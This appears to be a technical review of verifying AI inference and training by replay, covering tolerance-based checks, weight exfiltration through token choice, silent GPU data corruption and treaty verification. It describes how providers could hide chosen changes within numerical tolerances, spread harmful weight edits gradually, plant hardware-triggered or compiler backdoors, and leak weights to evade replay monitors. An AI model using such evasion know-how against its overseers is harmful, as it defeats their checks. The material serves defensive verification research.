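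The zero success rates for Qwen3-8B are weaker evidence than they seem, because the target tokens started far below the top-ranked token. Even the closest group, a fifth of the vocabulary, contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a target chosen from it at random is rarely the second-ranked token. The published averages imply a starting gap of about 18 logits in that group. The failed attacks closed this gap by 0.77 logits under the measured thresholds and by 2.05 logits when the thresholds were three times as wide.

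A shift of 0.77 could reverse many near ties. *Vega-Fafnir* found a gap of 0.25 or less at 4.5% of positions in one set of measurements, so a provider could probably decide near ties while staying within TAO's thresholds. Yao and colleagues don't report attacks aimed at the second-ranked token. Their proposed rule for near ties would prevent some of this manipulation, but only where the gap is below the rule's limit.

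The honest differences in each operation were tiny, so the same figure also shows how chosen changes build up. A verifier that compared the final logits with its own full replay would probably notice a shift of 0.77. But TAO then searches for a single operation at fault, and it might find that every operation stayed within its own threshold.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a check is safe. Yao and colleagues attacked 250 inputs under the measured thresholds and never succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 1.2%. A better search method might also succeed where theirs failed. Early schemes for checking training from saved checkpoints also looked secure until other researchers forged records that passed.

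### Harmful changes within BF16 noise

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, describe AFTUNE, a system for auditing fine-tuning and inference on a provider's computers. AFTUNE divides a model into blocks of consecutive layers, and the provider commits to the numbers that pass between blocks. The client later picks some blocks to check. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the provider can't tamper with, recomputes each of these blocks from its recorded inputs. A block passes if

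‖recomputed output − recorded output‖ / ‖recorded output‖ ≤ τ

where τ is the tolerance and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares.

Jin and colleagues measured the honest error between an NVIDIA GPU and the Intel processor that did the checking. They also looked for the smallest changes at the block boundaries that would alter the model's prediction. With BF16, these harmful changes were within or near the range of honest error in many configurations, so a tolerance loose enough for honest runs would accept some of these attacks. With FP32, honest errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than with BF16, well below the smallest harmful change. Jin and colleagues recommend at least FP32 for inference that a client wants to verify.

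They point out that the attack is hard to carry out on live requests, because the provider would have to finish its search before the customer expected an answer. They treat this as a practical obstacle, not a guarantee against the attack. The attack would be easier on overnight jobs or on prompts the provider could predict.

### Why the two experiments differ

| | TAO | AFTUNE |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP32 | BF16, FP32 and FP64 (64 bits) |
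| Unit checked | One operation | One or more layers |
| Machines compared | Four types of NVIDIA GPU | NVIDIA GPU and Intel processor |
| Limit | Many percentiles of the differences | One relative error for the whole output |
| Attacker's goal | A wrong answer drawn at random from a group | Any different prediction, or a chosen one |

The two results are compatible, since neither group found an attack that fitted within measured FP32 noise. They differ mostly because BF16's unit roundoff is 65,536 times as large as FP32's, so the verifier has to accept much larger differences in BF16. TAO's experiment shows a similar effect within FP32, where some attacks succeeded under the calculated bounds, which are much wider than the measured noise.

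How much a dishonest provider must change the model's output scores also depends on its goal. To change a prediction to any other token, it only has to raise the second-ranked token above the first. Forcing a token from far down the ranking takes a much larger change.

When a model is checked block by block, a longer block accumulates more rounding error, so it needs a wider tolerance. But a model with longer blocks has fewer boundaries where the provider can insert a change, and Jin and colleagues found that the smallest harmful change grew as blocks got longer.

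### Changing the weights a little at a time

Jin and colleagues also looked for the smallest change to the weights that would plant a harmful behaviour during fine-tuning. They made the task easier by allowing changes to every weight and requiring success on only one input. Even in BF16, the change had to be orders of magnitude larger than the honest error in the recomputed weights. If a provider made the whole change in one block of steps, a client that checked that block would therefore find an error above the tolerance.

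This doesn't rule out a gradual change. AFTUNE starts each check from the weights the provider committed to, so a deviation that passes in one block becomes part of the starting point for the next. A provider could make a harmful change 1,000 times as large as the tolerance by adding a thousandth of it in each of 1,000 successive blocks. Unintended errors as large as the tolerance would add up to only about 32 times the tolerance over those blocks if their directions were random. Jin and colleagues don't test this attack, and later training steps might shrink or amplify the added changes.

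Tiny numerical differences can also matter when the provider runs the agreed computation correctly, if somebody has tampered with the model beforehand. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, altered image classifiers to label selected images differently on different GPUs, even in FP32. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, built models whose hidden triggers worked only after compilation with an unmodified compiler.

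### Saving money inside the tolerance

A provider that runs a cheaper computation, such as one with weights stored in fewer bits, usually can't choose the errors that result. Yao and colleagues expect undeclared compression and swapped models to fall far outside even TAO's calculated FP32 bounds. The wider tolerance needed for BF16 leaves more room for such changes to go undetected. In *DiFR*'s tests, an 8-bit KV cache looked much like honest inference on a different set-up.

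TAO also relies on fines to make cheap cheating unprofitable. Yao and colleagues calculate that the fine has to satisfy

fine > saving per job / (chance of catching a cheat − chance of fining an honest provider)

If using a smaller model saves a provider $1 a job, the verifier catches 5% of cheats, and honest providers are wrongly fined 0.1% of the time, the fine has to be more than about $20 to make cheating less profitable than honesty.

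They argue that a successful attack to steer an answer would cost the provider far more than it earns from the job. This comparison counts only the fee, and a provider that gained from a changed loan decision or a security hole in a customer's code might be willing to spend much more.

### Information hidden in the choice of tokens

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* considers an attacker who has taken over a company's inference server and wants to smuggle out the model's weights. The attacker can't send the weights openly, but can encode them in ordinary answers. Wherever the model could plausibly continue with several tokens, the choice of token can carry information to an accomplice who reads the text. Without a check, an answer can carry almost as many bits as the entropy of the model's token choices.

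The proposed defence replays each answer on a trusted server with the same random seed, as in Token-DiFR. If both servers computed identical logits, only one token would be correct at each position, so the choice of token could carry no hidden information. But small numerical differences occur even when the original server is honest, so the verifier has to accept a second token at some positions where two tokens nearly tie. A choice between two tokens carries at most one bit, so the verifier can limit how much information leaks by accepting alternatives at very few positions.

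For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the paper reports that the check cuts the information an attacker can extract to less than 0.5%. In its example, a server that could leak a 1 TB model in about a day would need more than 200 days with the check. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, while the introduction gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to each token, a million tokens would produce 100 false alarms at 0.01% and up to 10,000 at 1%.

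The protection also depends on the prompts. According to *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026), an attacker can halve the slowdown, to a factor of about 100, by sending prompts that make the model's next token unusually uncertain.

An attacker can keep each answer within the normal range and leak the weights a little at a time. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore add up evidence over many answers. Counting mismatched tokens isn't much help, because 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. But honest mismatches cluster at near ties. They occurred at roughly 10% to 40% of positions where the gap between the top two totals (logit plus random number) was smallest, and at fewer than 0.1% of positions where it was widest.

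The test checks whether each answer contains a mismatch at a gap wider than some limit. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after every answer by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a weight based only on earlier answers. With q at 10% and λ at 2, a mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8 and its absence multiplies it by 0.8. If 10% of answers contain a mismatch, the average factor is exactly 1. If 30% do, the score typically reaches 200 after about 35 answers.

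Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues average seven such scores, each with a different limit on the gap, and raise an alarm when the average reaches 200. If the estimates of q are high enough, the chance that an honest server triggers an alarm is at most 0.5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for errors in the estimates raises this bound to 1%. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and server software stay the same as when they estimated q.

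The table shows how attackers with and without access to the random numbers used for sampling fared within 250 answers. An attacker with access can see which positions are near ties and leak information only there.

| Model | Without the random numbers: median answers before an alarm | With them: highest leak tested, in bits per token | With them: streams detected at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
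| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The test detected every stream from the attacker who lacked the random numbers and raised no alarms on honest traffic. But the 1,000 streams for each setting were resampled from a limited set of answers, so they aren't 1,000 independent trials. The attacker who has the random numbers is also the more realistic threat if the compromised server does its own sampling.

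In the two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest mismatches occurred more often at wide gaps, which made the attacker harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that expert routing is the cause, but four models are too few to separate its effect from other differences between the models.

They also tried a simpler alarm that goes off at the first token the earlier exfiltration paper would classify as dangerous. It missed every stream from the attacker who lacked the random numbers and went off on nearly all the honest streams. The earlier paper doesn't specify how to combine tokens over time, so this alarm is only one way to use its classification.

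At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a 1 TB model would take about 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit password or encryption key would take only about 8,400. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore conclude that replay can limit this kind of leak but can't prevent it entirely.

### Reducing the room for chosen deviations

The evidence is clearest for higher precision, since both TAO and AFTUNE found a wide margin between measured FP32 noise and the attacks they tried. But the provider has to run the model in FP32 from the start, despite the extra overhead, because replaying a BF16 answer in FP32 doesn't remove the provider's own rounding errors.

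Checking smaller blocks makes it easier to detect a change confined to part of the model. Jin and colleagues give the example of a provider that changes 10% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B at one step. With blocks of four layers, the change can fit into one block, so a client who checks half of all blocks finds it half the time. With blocks of two layers, the change affects at least two blocks, and the chance of finding it rises to about 75%. However, recording smaller blocks takes more time. Blocks of two layers and four steps added 36% to Llama-3.1-8B's fine-tuning time, compared with 18% for blocks of four layers and 16 steps. To catch changes spread over many blocks, the verifier also has to compare results over longer stretches.

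Testing for biased errors is a more direct way to tell honest deviations from chosen ones. The test by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues does this for tokens. For intermediate values, a verifier could calculate how far the accepted differences together move the leading logits and compare the result with honest runs. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues tested such a check. It would need a baseline from honest runs on each type of chip, because Tensor Cores that cut off extra bits also produce biased errors.

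Exact replay leaves no numerical tolerance in which to hide changes, but it can't detect tampering that is already in the committed weights. If a model contains a hardware-triggered backdoor, a replay on the same type of GPU will reproduce the backdoor's output bit for bit.

A verifier could combine the methods by checking most records against a tolerance and replaying a random sample exactly on matching hardware. If it replays 1% of the records and the provider has steered 100 answers, the chance of catching at least one is 63%. The provider would still have to make every answer reproducible.

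## Faulty chips that silently compute wrong results

Exact replay depends on both machines calculating correctly, which deterministic kernels cannot guarantee. A defective processor can return a wrong number without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. An honest provider can then fail the check even if the verifier uses the same type of chip, software and settings.

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google's data centres had a few "mercurial" processor cores per several thousand machines. These cores seemed to work normally but occasionally corrupted a result. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021), from Facebook (now Meta), found that processors' error-reporting systems miss such faults and that engineers can take months to trace one. Meta (2025) describes a case where one wrong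 calculation made rows of data disappear from an application.

### Why the chip reports no error

Data-centre GPUs protect their memory with error-correcting code (ECC), which stores a few check bits with each piece of data. If a stored bit flips, the data and the check bits no longer match, so the memory can repair the flip or report it. But if an arithmetic unit adds 2 and 3 and gets 7, the memory stores 7 with the correct check bits for 7. ECC does not detect this error because it happened before the number reached the memory.

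In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in a detailed model of a data-centre GPU with ECC. About 25,000 of their tests ended in silent corruption, while 28,000 ended in a reported error or a hung program. Hardware monitoring doesn't help much either. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 faulty GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. The GPUs' clock speeds and temperatures looked normal, and their ECC error counts were unrelated to the wrong results.

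Many defects cause errors only under certain conditions. A signal has to pass through a chain of transistors within one clock cycle. If one path is slightly too slow, the chip may read an old value instead of the new one. A lower supply voltage slows transistors down, and temperature also changes their speed, so the same path can be fast enough at one moment and too slow at another. Only some inputs use that path, so the error also depends on the data. Tung and colleagues cite research by Intel and two universities that identifies timing problems as the main source of silent errors in ordinary processors.

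One of ByteDance's GPUs multiplied FP32 matrices incorrectly only when the inputs fell within particular ranges. Zheng and colleagues also tested four GPUs that all gave correct products in FP16 and BF16 but wrong ones in FP32, a 64-bit format, or both.

Only 25% of ByteDance's cases appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year afterward. Zheng and colleagues attribute the later cases to wear from heavy use, which gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* instead says that about 80% of silent errors probably come from defects that factory tests missed. Both explanations could be partly right, since a chip can leave the factory with a defect that causes no visible error for a year.

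### Errors that deterministic software can't remove

Matching the order of additions and the rounding rules removes rounding differences but not hardware faults. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a small training job 50 times on a faulty GPU with identical settings, and only one run gave a different result. Exact integer arithmetic doesn't help either, because two of the four GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested multiplied 8-bit integers incorrectly.

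A single error can also be far larger than any rounding difference. Lei and colleagues traced their GPU's fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated that multiplication 920,000 times. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number close to zero, a large positive number, or infinity.

In Tung and colleagues' simulations, 51% of the wrong values were zeros, 48% were other ordinary-looking numbers, and only 1% were infinities or "not a number" results. Software that looks only for infinities and "not a number" results would miss nearly all of these errors. One of ByteDance's GPUs gave results that were off by less than 0.001, which a tolerance for rounding might accept. A verifier therefore can't tell from the size of a difference whether a fault caused it.

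### Training on faulty machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied real faults in 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both with deterministic software. The healthy machines all produced bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference within a pair came from a fault. They copied correct values onto the faulty machine at different points in training to separate immediate errors from accumulated ones.

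| What they compared | What they corrected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of attention and feed-forward layers | Every output, before the next layer used it | 12 of the 15 machines made errors; the worst got 2.9% of attention outputs wrong in the forward pass |
| Gradients | The weights, after every update | The difference was never more than 5.1% of the gradient's size |
| Weights and loss | Nothing | The weights drifted apart while the loss stayed almost identical |

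In the uncorrected runs, most machines' weights drifted at similar rates, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Summers and Dinneen had seen something similar when they changed one bit in an image classifier. The size of the original change hardly mattered. One faulty machine made no errors for about 450 steps, and then its weights drifted quickly.

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on six sets of questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from healthy machines, and the answers differed no more than when the training data was in a different order. But on one set, the loss jumped near the end of training on one machine, and the finished model scored 0%. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, a follow-up from January 2026, found that the damage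 depends strongly on how stable the training is.

Measuring a fault can make it less frequent. One machine rarely made errors when Ma and colleagues corrected every layer, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they corrected only the weights. They suspect that the extra copying needed to correct every layer left the processors less busy. Zheng and colleagues also saw error rates fall on two GPUs when they recorded intermediate results. A verifier that slows down a replay to record more detail may therefore fail to reproduce the fault.

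### How often an honest replay would fail

Ma and colleagues cite Meta's 2024 report on training Llama 3, which attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption. Training used about 16,000 GPUs, so the rate was about one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Ma and colleagues also cite Google's estimate of one silent corruption event every week or two during Gemini training, but that can't be converted to a rate per chip-hour without the number of chips.

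The best figure from 2026 comes from Lei and colleagues, whose monitoring system, Aegis, found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Other recent sources don't give enough information to calculate a rate. Zheng and colleagues found 40 faulty GPUs but don't say how many they monitored. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the problems Meta had to solve in its new AMD GPUs but doesn't give its frequency.

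SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, puts the rate in large data centres at around one fault per thousand devices. ByteDance's 13 faulty GPUs would be a similar rate, 1.3 per thousand, if all of its hours came from a single cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

Suppose faults occur independently at a rate of r per GPU-hour. The chance of at least one in N GPU-hours is

1 − e^(−rN)

A one-hour segment on 16,000 GPUs takes 16,000 GPU-hours to run and another 16,000 to replay, so N is 32,000. At ByteDance's rate, rN is about 0.0165, so an honest segment has a 1.6% chance of failing because of a fault in the run or the replay. The table gives the results for other cluster sizes.

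| GPUs in the run | One segment, Llama 3 rate | One segment, ByteDance rate | At least one failure in 100 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0005% | 0.0008% | 0.05–0.08% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.10% | 6–10% |
| 16,000 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60–81% |
| 100,000 | 5.6% | 9.8% | over 99% |

A verifier can almost ignore silent corruption when a model is served on eight GPUs, but in a very large training run it should expect corruption to make some honest segments fail verification.

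These figures are lower bounds because they exclude undetected events. Llama 3's six events include only those that interrupted training. One of Ma and colleagues' machines kept producing wrong gradients while its loss matched the healthy machine's, so a team watching only the loss would have missed the fault. A single reported incident can also cover many hours of wrong results before engineers find the chip.

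Faults aren't independent either. Every fault Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the GPU where it first appeared, so failed segments would come in clusters. But an isolated error makes only its own segment fail, because later segments start from checkpoints that already include it.

### Telling a fault from cheating

A mismatch can mean that the provider cheated, that its hardware failed, or that the verifier's hardware failed. A provider that cheated could blame its hardware. A verifier could adapt ByteDance's diagnostic methods, but they weren't designed to handle dishonesty, since a company looking for its own bad GPUs has no reason to lie about them.

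The verifier can start by repeating the segment on a second set of machines with the same type of chip, the same software and the same number of GPUs. The number of GPUs matters because Zheng and colleagues found that moving from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the training loss more than a faulty GPU did.

| Result of the second replay | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| It matches the provider's | A fault in the verifier's first set of machines | Withdraw the mismatch and test those machines |
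| It matches the verifier's first replay | Cheating or a fault at the provider | Look for the first wrong operation |
| It matches neither | An uncontrolled setting, or more than one fault | Check the software and the order of sums before accusing anyone |

Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, settles disagreements in a similar way. It gives two groups of machines the same data and compares hashes of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. If the hashes differ, it brings in a third group to break the tie.

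To find the first wrong operation, the verifier needs hashes of each GPU's results that the provider logged during the run. The provider can't generate them later, because an intermittent fault may not happen again. A real fault should first appear in one GPU's results and then spread, while a changed learning rate would affect the updates on every GPU at once. Tung and colleagues also found that wrong values tend to occur at regular intervals, such as every 16th output, because GPUs process data in groups. Such a pattern supports the provider's explanation but doesn't prove it, because a provider that knows the pattern could imitate it with a deliberate change on one GPU.

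The verifier can then test the suspect chip. The provider should have committed beforehand to a list of which GPU did which work, or it could keep one faulty GPU and blame it for every wrong result. General hardware tests may miss the fault. Such tests found only 20% to 37.5% of faulty GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, although Lei and colleagues cite about 70% for production use. Meta (2022) reports that periodic tests missed faults that occurred between tests or only with certain data.

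Repeating the disputed calculation with its original data is a better test, but it can take a long time. On ByteDance's faulty GPUs, the share of replays that gave a wrong result ranged from all of them to one in 100 million. If a chip fails once in 1,000 replays, the verifier needs about 3,000 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. If it fails once in 100 million, the verifier needs about 300 million, which is impractical. An error during the test makes the provider's claim more believable, but finding no error doesn't refute it.

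The verifier should therefore record how often the provider blames faulty chips. At ByteDance's rate, 100 one-hour segments on 16,000 GPUs would have an average of 0.8 faults on the provider's side. If faults were independent, an honest provider would have four or more about 1% of the time. Since the true rate may be higher and faults cluster, the verifier should count separate faulty chips instead of failed segments. Too many faulty chips would justify a closer inspection but wouldn't prove cheating. If the provider blames the same chip repeatedly, the verifier can ask why it is still in use.

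### Catching faults before the provider commits

An honest provider can avoid many of these disputes by finding errors before it commits to a checkpoint. The most direct method is to run everything twice and compare the results, which doubles the computation. Running it three times lets the provider take the majority result.

Checksums take much less work. They check a matrix product the same way as Chen and colleagues' random summaries, but with plain row sums. Ma and colleagues tried this in FP32, and it regularly flagged errors on only one of their faulty machines. They suggest that the other errors were too small to exceed the rounding allowance or happened outside the matrix multiplications. In BF16, the check raised false alarms on healthy machines.

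Aegis reduces the rounding noise by taking the sums from the Tensor Cores' FP32 totals, before the GPU rounds them to BF16. It then repeats suspicious calculations when the GPU would otherwise be idle and checks whether the bits match. Many training systems discard some results of the forward pass to save memory and recompute them in the backward pass, so Aegis also checks that the two versions match exactly. After ByteDance installed Aegis, other checks found only one fault that Aegis had missed, but those checks may have missed faults too.

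Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, protect only the parts of the model where injected faults did the most damage. For example, they recompute the step in which attention compares queries with keys. After an alarm, the provider may need to repeat only the latest training step. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that this effectively limited the damage.

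| Method | Added time or computation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Run everything twice | 100% | Detects errors unless both runs make the same one |
| Run everything three times | 200% | Can also correct errors by majority |
| Aegis | 0.86% | 18 real incidents at ByteDance |
| TrainSDC | 1.65–6.76% | Training stayed close to normal with injected faults in two small models |
| SDCHunter, during diagnosis | Under 4% | Identified all confirmed faulty GPUs and 91% of injected faults |
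| Hashes after every kernel | 684% | Can locate the exact operation |

Aegis and SDCHunter both need deterministic computation. Zheng and colleagues report that deterministic training changed the time per step by less than 0.01%, far less than the slowdowns in most other published tests. That figure comes from ByteDance's own systems, and nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed it.

A provider that uses such monitoring could also commit to a record of each alarm as it occurs. If a mismatch is later blamed on a fault, the verifier can check whether the provider reported that fault before the dispute began.

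## Replaying declared training runs under a treaty or regulation

A regulator or a rival state may want to know whether a developer trained a model within agreed limits, such as a cap on total computation or a ban on certain training data. Replay can test the developer's account of a training run. It can't show whether the developer declared every run, so proposals to use replay under a law or treaty also need a way to find undeclared runs.

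### From a chip's memory to a declared run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, interrupt the chip at random times and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory. The provider would store this snapshot, and the chip would log a hash of it. The times must be random because a provider that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

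For every run, the provider also keeps a transcript, which contains the training code and settings, the data in the order of use, and regular checkpoints. The check then works like this:

1. The provider gives the verifier hashes of the snapshots and of the matching transcripts. It may also have to commit to its code, settings and data before training starts, when it can't yet know what weights a snapshot will catch.
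2. The verifier picks chips at random. Inspectors check each chip's serial number and logged hashes, and look for signs of tampering.
3. The verifier picks segments of the transcripts to replay. The provider learns which ones only after it has committed to all of them.
4. The provider loads the files for those segments into a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides oversee and that has no connection to the outside. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, repeats the training from a checkpoint, and compares the result with the snapshot.
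5. The cluster outputs only "passed" or "failed". A failure starts an investigation, and Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

In Shavit's scheme, the hash proves that the provider has handed over the weights that the chip logged. The cluster then checks whether its own weights are within an agreed distance of the provider's, so the two sets don't have to be bit-identical.

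Inspectors can leave most chips alone. Shavit projects that training a model with a trillion parameters would take 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to keep about 4,000 H100 chips busy for a year at peak speed. If the provider owns 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen one has a 4% chance of having worked on the run. With one snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of holding at least one from the past 30 days. The chance of both is about 3.8%, so 60 inspections a year find a relevant snapshot with a probability of

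1 − (1 − 0.038)⁶⁰ ≈ 90%

A run about a thirteenth as large would need 771 inspections a year. Early snapshots can't prove a violation, because the provider might have stopped before reaching the legal limit. This guarantee therefore covers only runs at least twice the limit.

### Why verifiers distrust loose tolerances

Shavit's replay step comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which aimed to let a model's owner prove that they had trained it. The verifier accepts a replayed segment if its final weights are close enough to the recorded ones. But as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out, many different checkpoints can fall within that distance, so passing the check makes a recorded segment plausible but doesn't prove that the training happened as recorded.

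Other researchers soon forged training records that passed verification. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two of the methods. A forger can choose starting weights that look random but are close to the finished model's, or alter training examples so that each step moves the model towards those final weights.

A fixed tolerance makes forgery easier. Suppose the verifier accepts a distance of 0.02 and the forger invents checkpoints that are 0.01 apart. A replay that left the weights exactly where they started would still pass. Choi and colleagues use a measure that takes the length of the segment into account:

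error = distance between the two end points / average distance that the two runs moved

A replay that doesn't move at all now has an error of 2, however close together the checkpoints are. If the two runs move equally far but at right angles to each other, the error is about 1.4.

This measure can also cause honest providers to fail verification, because numerical differences over a long segment from one of the sensitive training stages that Liu and colleagues found might exceed any useful limit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists a forgery-resistant version of the scheme as unsolved.

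### Checking the training data

Choi and colleagues want to prove which data produced a model. To stop a provider from designing examples for particular training steps, they require the provider to hash every example, combine the hashes with a short random number, and use the result as the seed for both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example gives a completely different order, so a forger can't know what the weights will be when training reaches the altered example.

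They also test the checkpoints without replaying anything. A model usually predicts an example unusually well just after training on it. For each example, the verifier computes

memorisation = average loss on held-out data − loss on the example

and checks whether this value jumps at the checkpoint that follows the example's segment. Invented checkpoints, such as points on a straight line between two real ones, don't show the jump. Testing 1% of the data costs about 1.3% as much as the original training.

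The memorisation test can't reveal data that the provider left out of the transcript, because the verifier has no examples of it to check. Choi and colleagues simulated such cheating in an 18-segment GPT-2 training run. They added undeclared data to one segment, either 5% computer code or 50% more web text. The memorisation test detected neither addition, but replaying the segment gave weights clearly farther from the recorded ones than repeated honest runs did. Replaying one segment takes about 5.6% of the run's compute, over four times as much as the memorisation tests.

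The result is weak evidence that the method would work under a treaty between states, because all the experiments used the same type of GPU. The differences between an honest run and its replay would probably be larger if the verifier had different chips. Choi and colleagues also say the method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or small changes to the weights that plant a backdoor.

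It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning either, because the model generates the data during training, so nobody can fix its order beforehand. Bitwise reproducible inference might close part of this gap by letting the verifier regenerate the model's answers from committed weights and seeds.

Even an exact replay does not prove that the code trained the model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a provider whose "training" code overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data. A replay would reproduce this bit for bit. They suggest that the verifier require the code to have the structure of gradient descent, and replace the provider's gradient calculation with one known to be correct. The replacement would probably add numbers in a different order, so this check must allow small rounding differences even when the main replay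 is exact.

### Widespread cheating and a single false segment

The formula for sampling a provider's records also applies to training segments. If the verifier replays a randomly chosen fraction p of the segments, and k segments are false, the chance of replaying at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| False segments | 1% replayed | 10% replayed | 50% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
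| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Replaying a small sample of segments works well against a provider that adds forbidden data throughout training, but it is almost useless against one that needs only one false segment. For example, the provider could declare the beginning of one run and the end of another as a single run. Every segment would replay correctly except the one at the join.

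Running tests that need little compute on every segment is a better defence here than replaying segments chosen at random. In Choi and colleagues' simulation, the weights jumped at the join, and later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from before it. The verifier can then replay the segment that the tests flag as suspicious.

The table also assumes that replaying a false segment always exposes it. If the tolerance is so wide that half the false segments pass, replaying 1% of a run with 100 false segments catches the provider 39% of the time instead of 63%.

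### The cost of replaying 1% of a run

Shavit's trillion-parameter projection gives a rough estimate of a training run's size and cost. If the H100s average half of Shavit's peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which Baker and colleagues describe as common in training, the run would take 2.94 million chip-days, or 100 days on 29,400 chips. At Baker and colleagues' price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $141 million.

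Replaying 1% of the run takes 29,400 chip-days, equal to one day's work for the provider's whole cluster, and costs about $1.4 million. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 29 days. These figures exclude the cost of building and guarding the trusted cluster.

Storage depends on segment length. A checkpoint with the weights and Adam's two averages in FP32 takes 12 TB. The table uses a 2024 price from Baker and colleagues of $90 for a 2 TB drive, and it excludes backup copies. The last column assumes that the provider cheats for two days in a row.

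| Segment length | Checkpoints | Storage | Cost of drives | Chance of catching the cheating with 1% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 1.2 PB | $54,000 | 2% |
| 1 hour | 2,400 | 29 PB | $1.3 million | 38% |
| 15 minutes | 9,600 | 115 PB | $5.2 million | 85% |

The replay costs the same in every row, but shorter segments spread the sample over more moments in the run. With 15-minute segments, however, the drives for checkpoints would cost nearly 4% as much as the training run. Baker and colleagues estimate a storage overhead of around 0.01%, but that is for storing the text that users send to a finished model.

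Deterministic training can reduce the storage needed. The provider could commit to a hash every 15 minutes but keep a full checkpoint only once an hour, which would cut storage from 115 PB to 29 PB. If the verifier chose a segment that started between two full checkpoints, the provider would recreate the missing checkpoint by rerunning up to 45 minutes of training. The rerun would have to be deterministic for the recreated checkpoint to match its hash. For a 1% sample, the reruns would add about 1.5% to the run's computation.

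The verifier could also pick its samples every day and let the provider delete the other checkpoints. But then it couldn't go back to an earlier stage if it became suspicious later.

### What nondeterminism adds

To compare hashes, the trusted cluster has to match the provider's chips and software, and the provider has to log its cluster layout. Shavit suggests building one trusted cluster for each type of training chip.

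Exact replay may cost the provider much more than the verifier. If deterministic kernels slowed the example run by 10%, they would add about $14 million to its cost, ten times the cost of replaying 1%. DeepSeek reports much smaller overheads, and Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure. So a developer that designs its system for exact replay may be able to afford it.

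Faulty chips would still cause false alarms. At ByteDance's rate of silent corruption, an honest provider would fail at least one of the example's 24 hourly segments about half the time. Baker and colleagues call hardware errors "very rare" and cite rates of up to 30 per billion device-hours. Those rates cover only memory errors, while ByteDance's rate of silent corruption in training works out to more than 500 per billion GPU-hours.

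The parties could agree on a tolerance instead. Baker and colleagues think that random hardware behaviour may be small enough to separate from cheating, but they rely on Choi and colleagues' experiments with one type of GPU. Two states would also want different tolerances, because a wide one protects the provider's side from false accusations and gives it more room to cheat. The states could settle part of the argument by training a public model on both sides' chips before the treaty takes effect and measuring the differences. Even a fair tolerance wouldn't stop a provider from making a large change gradually over many segments.

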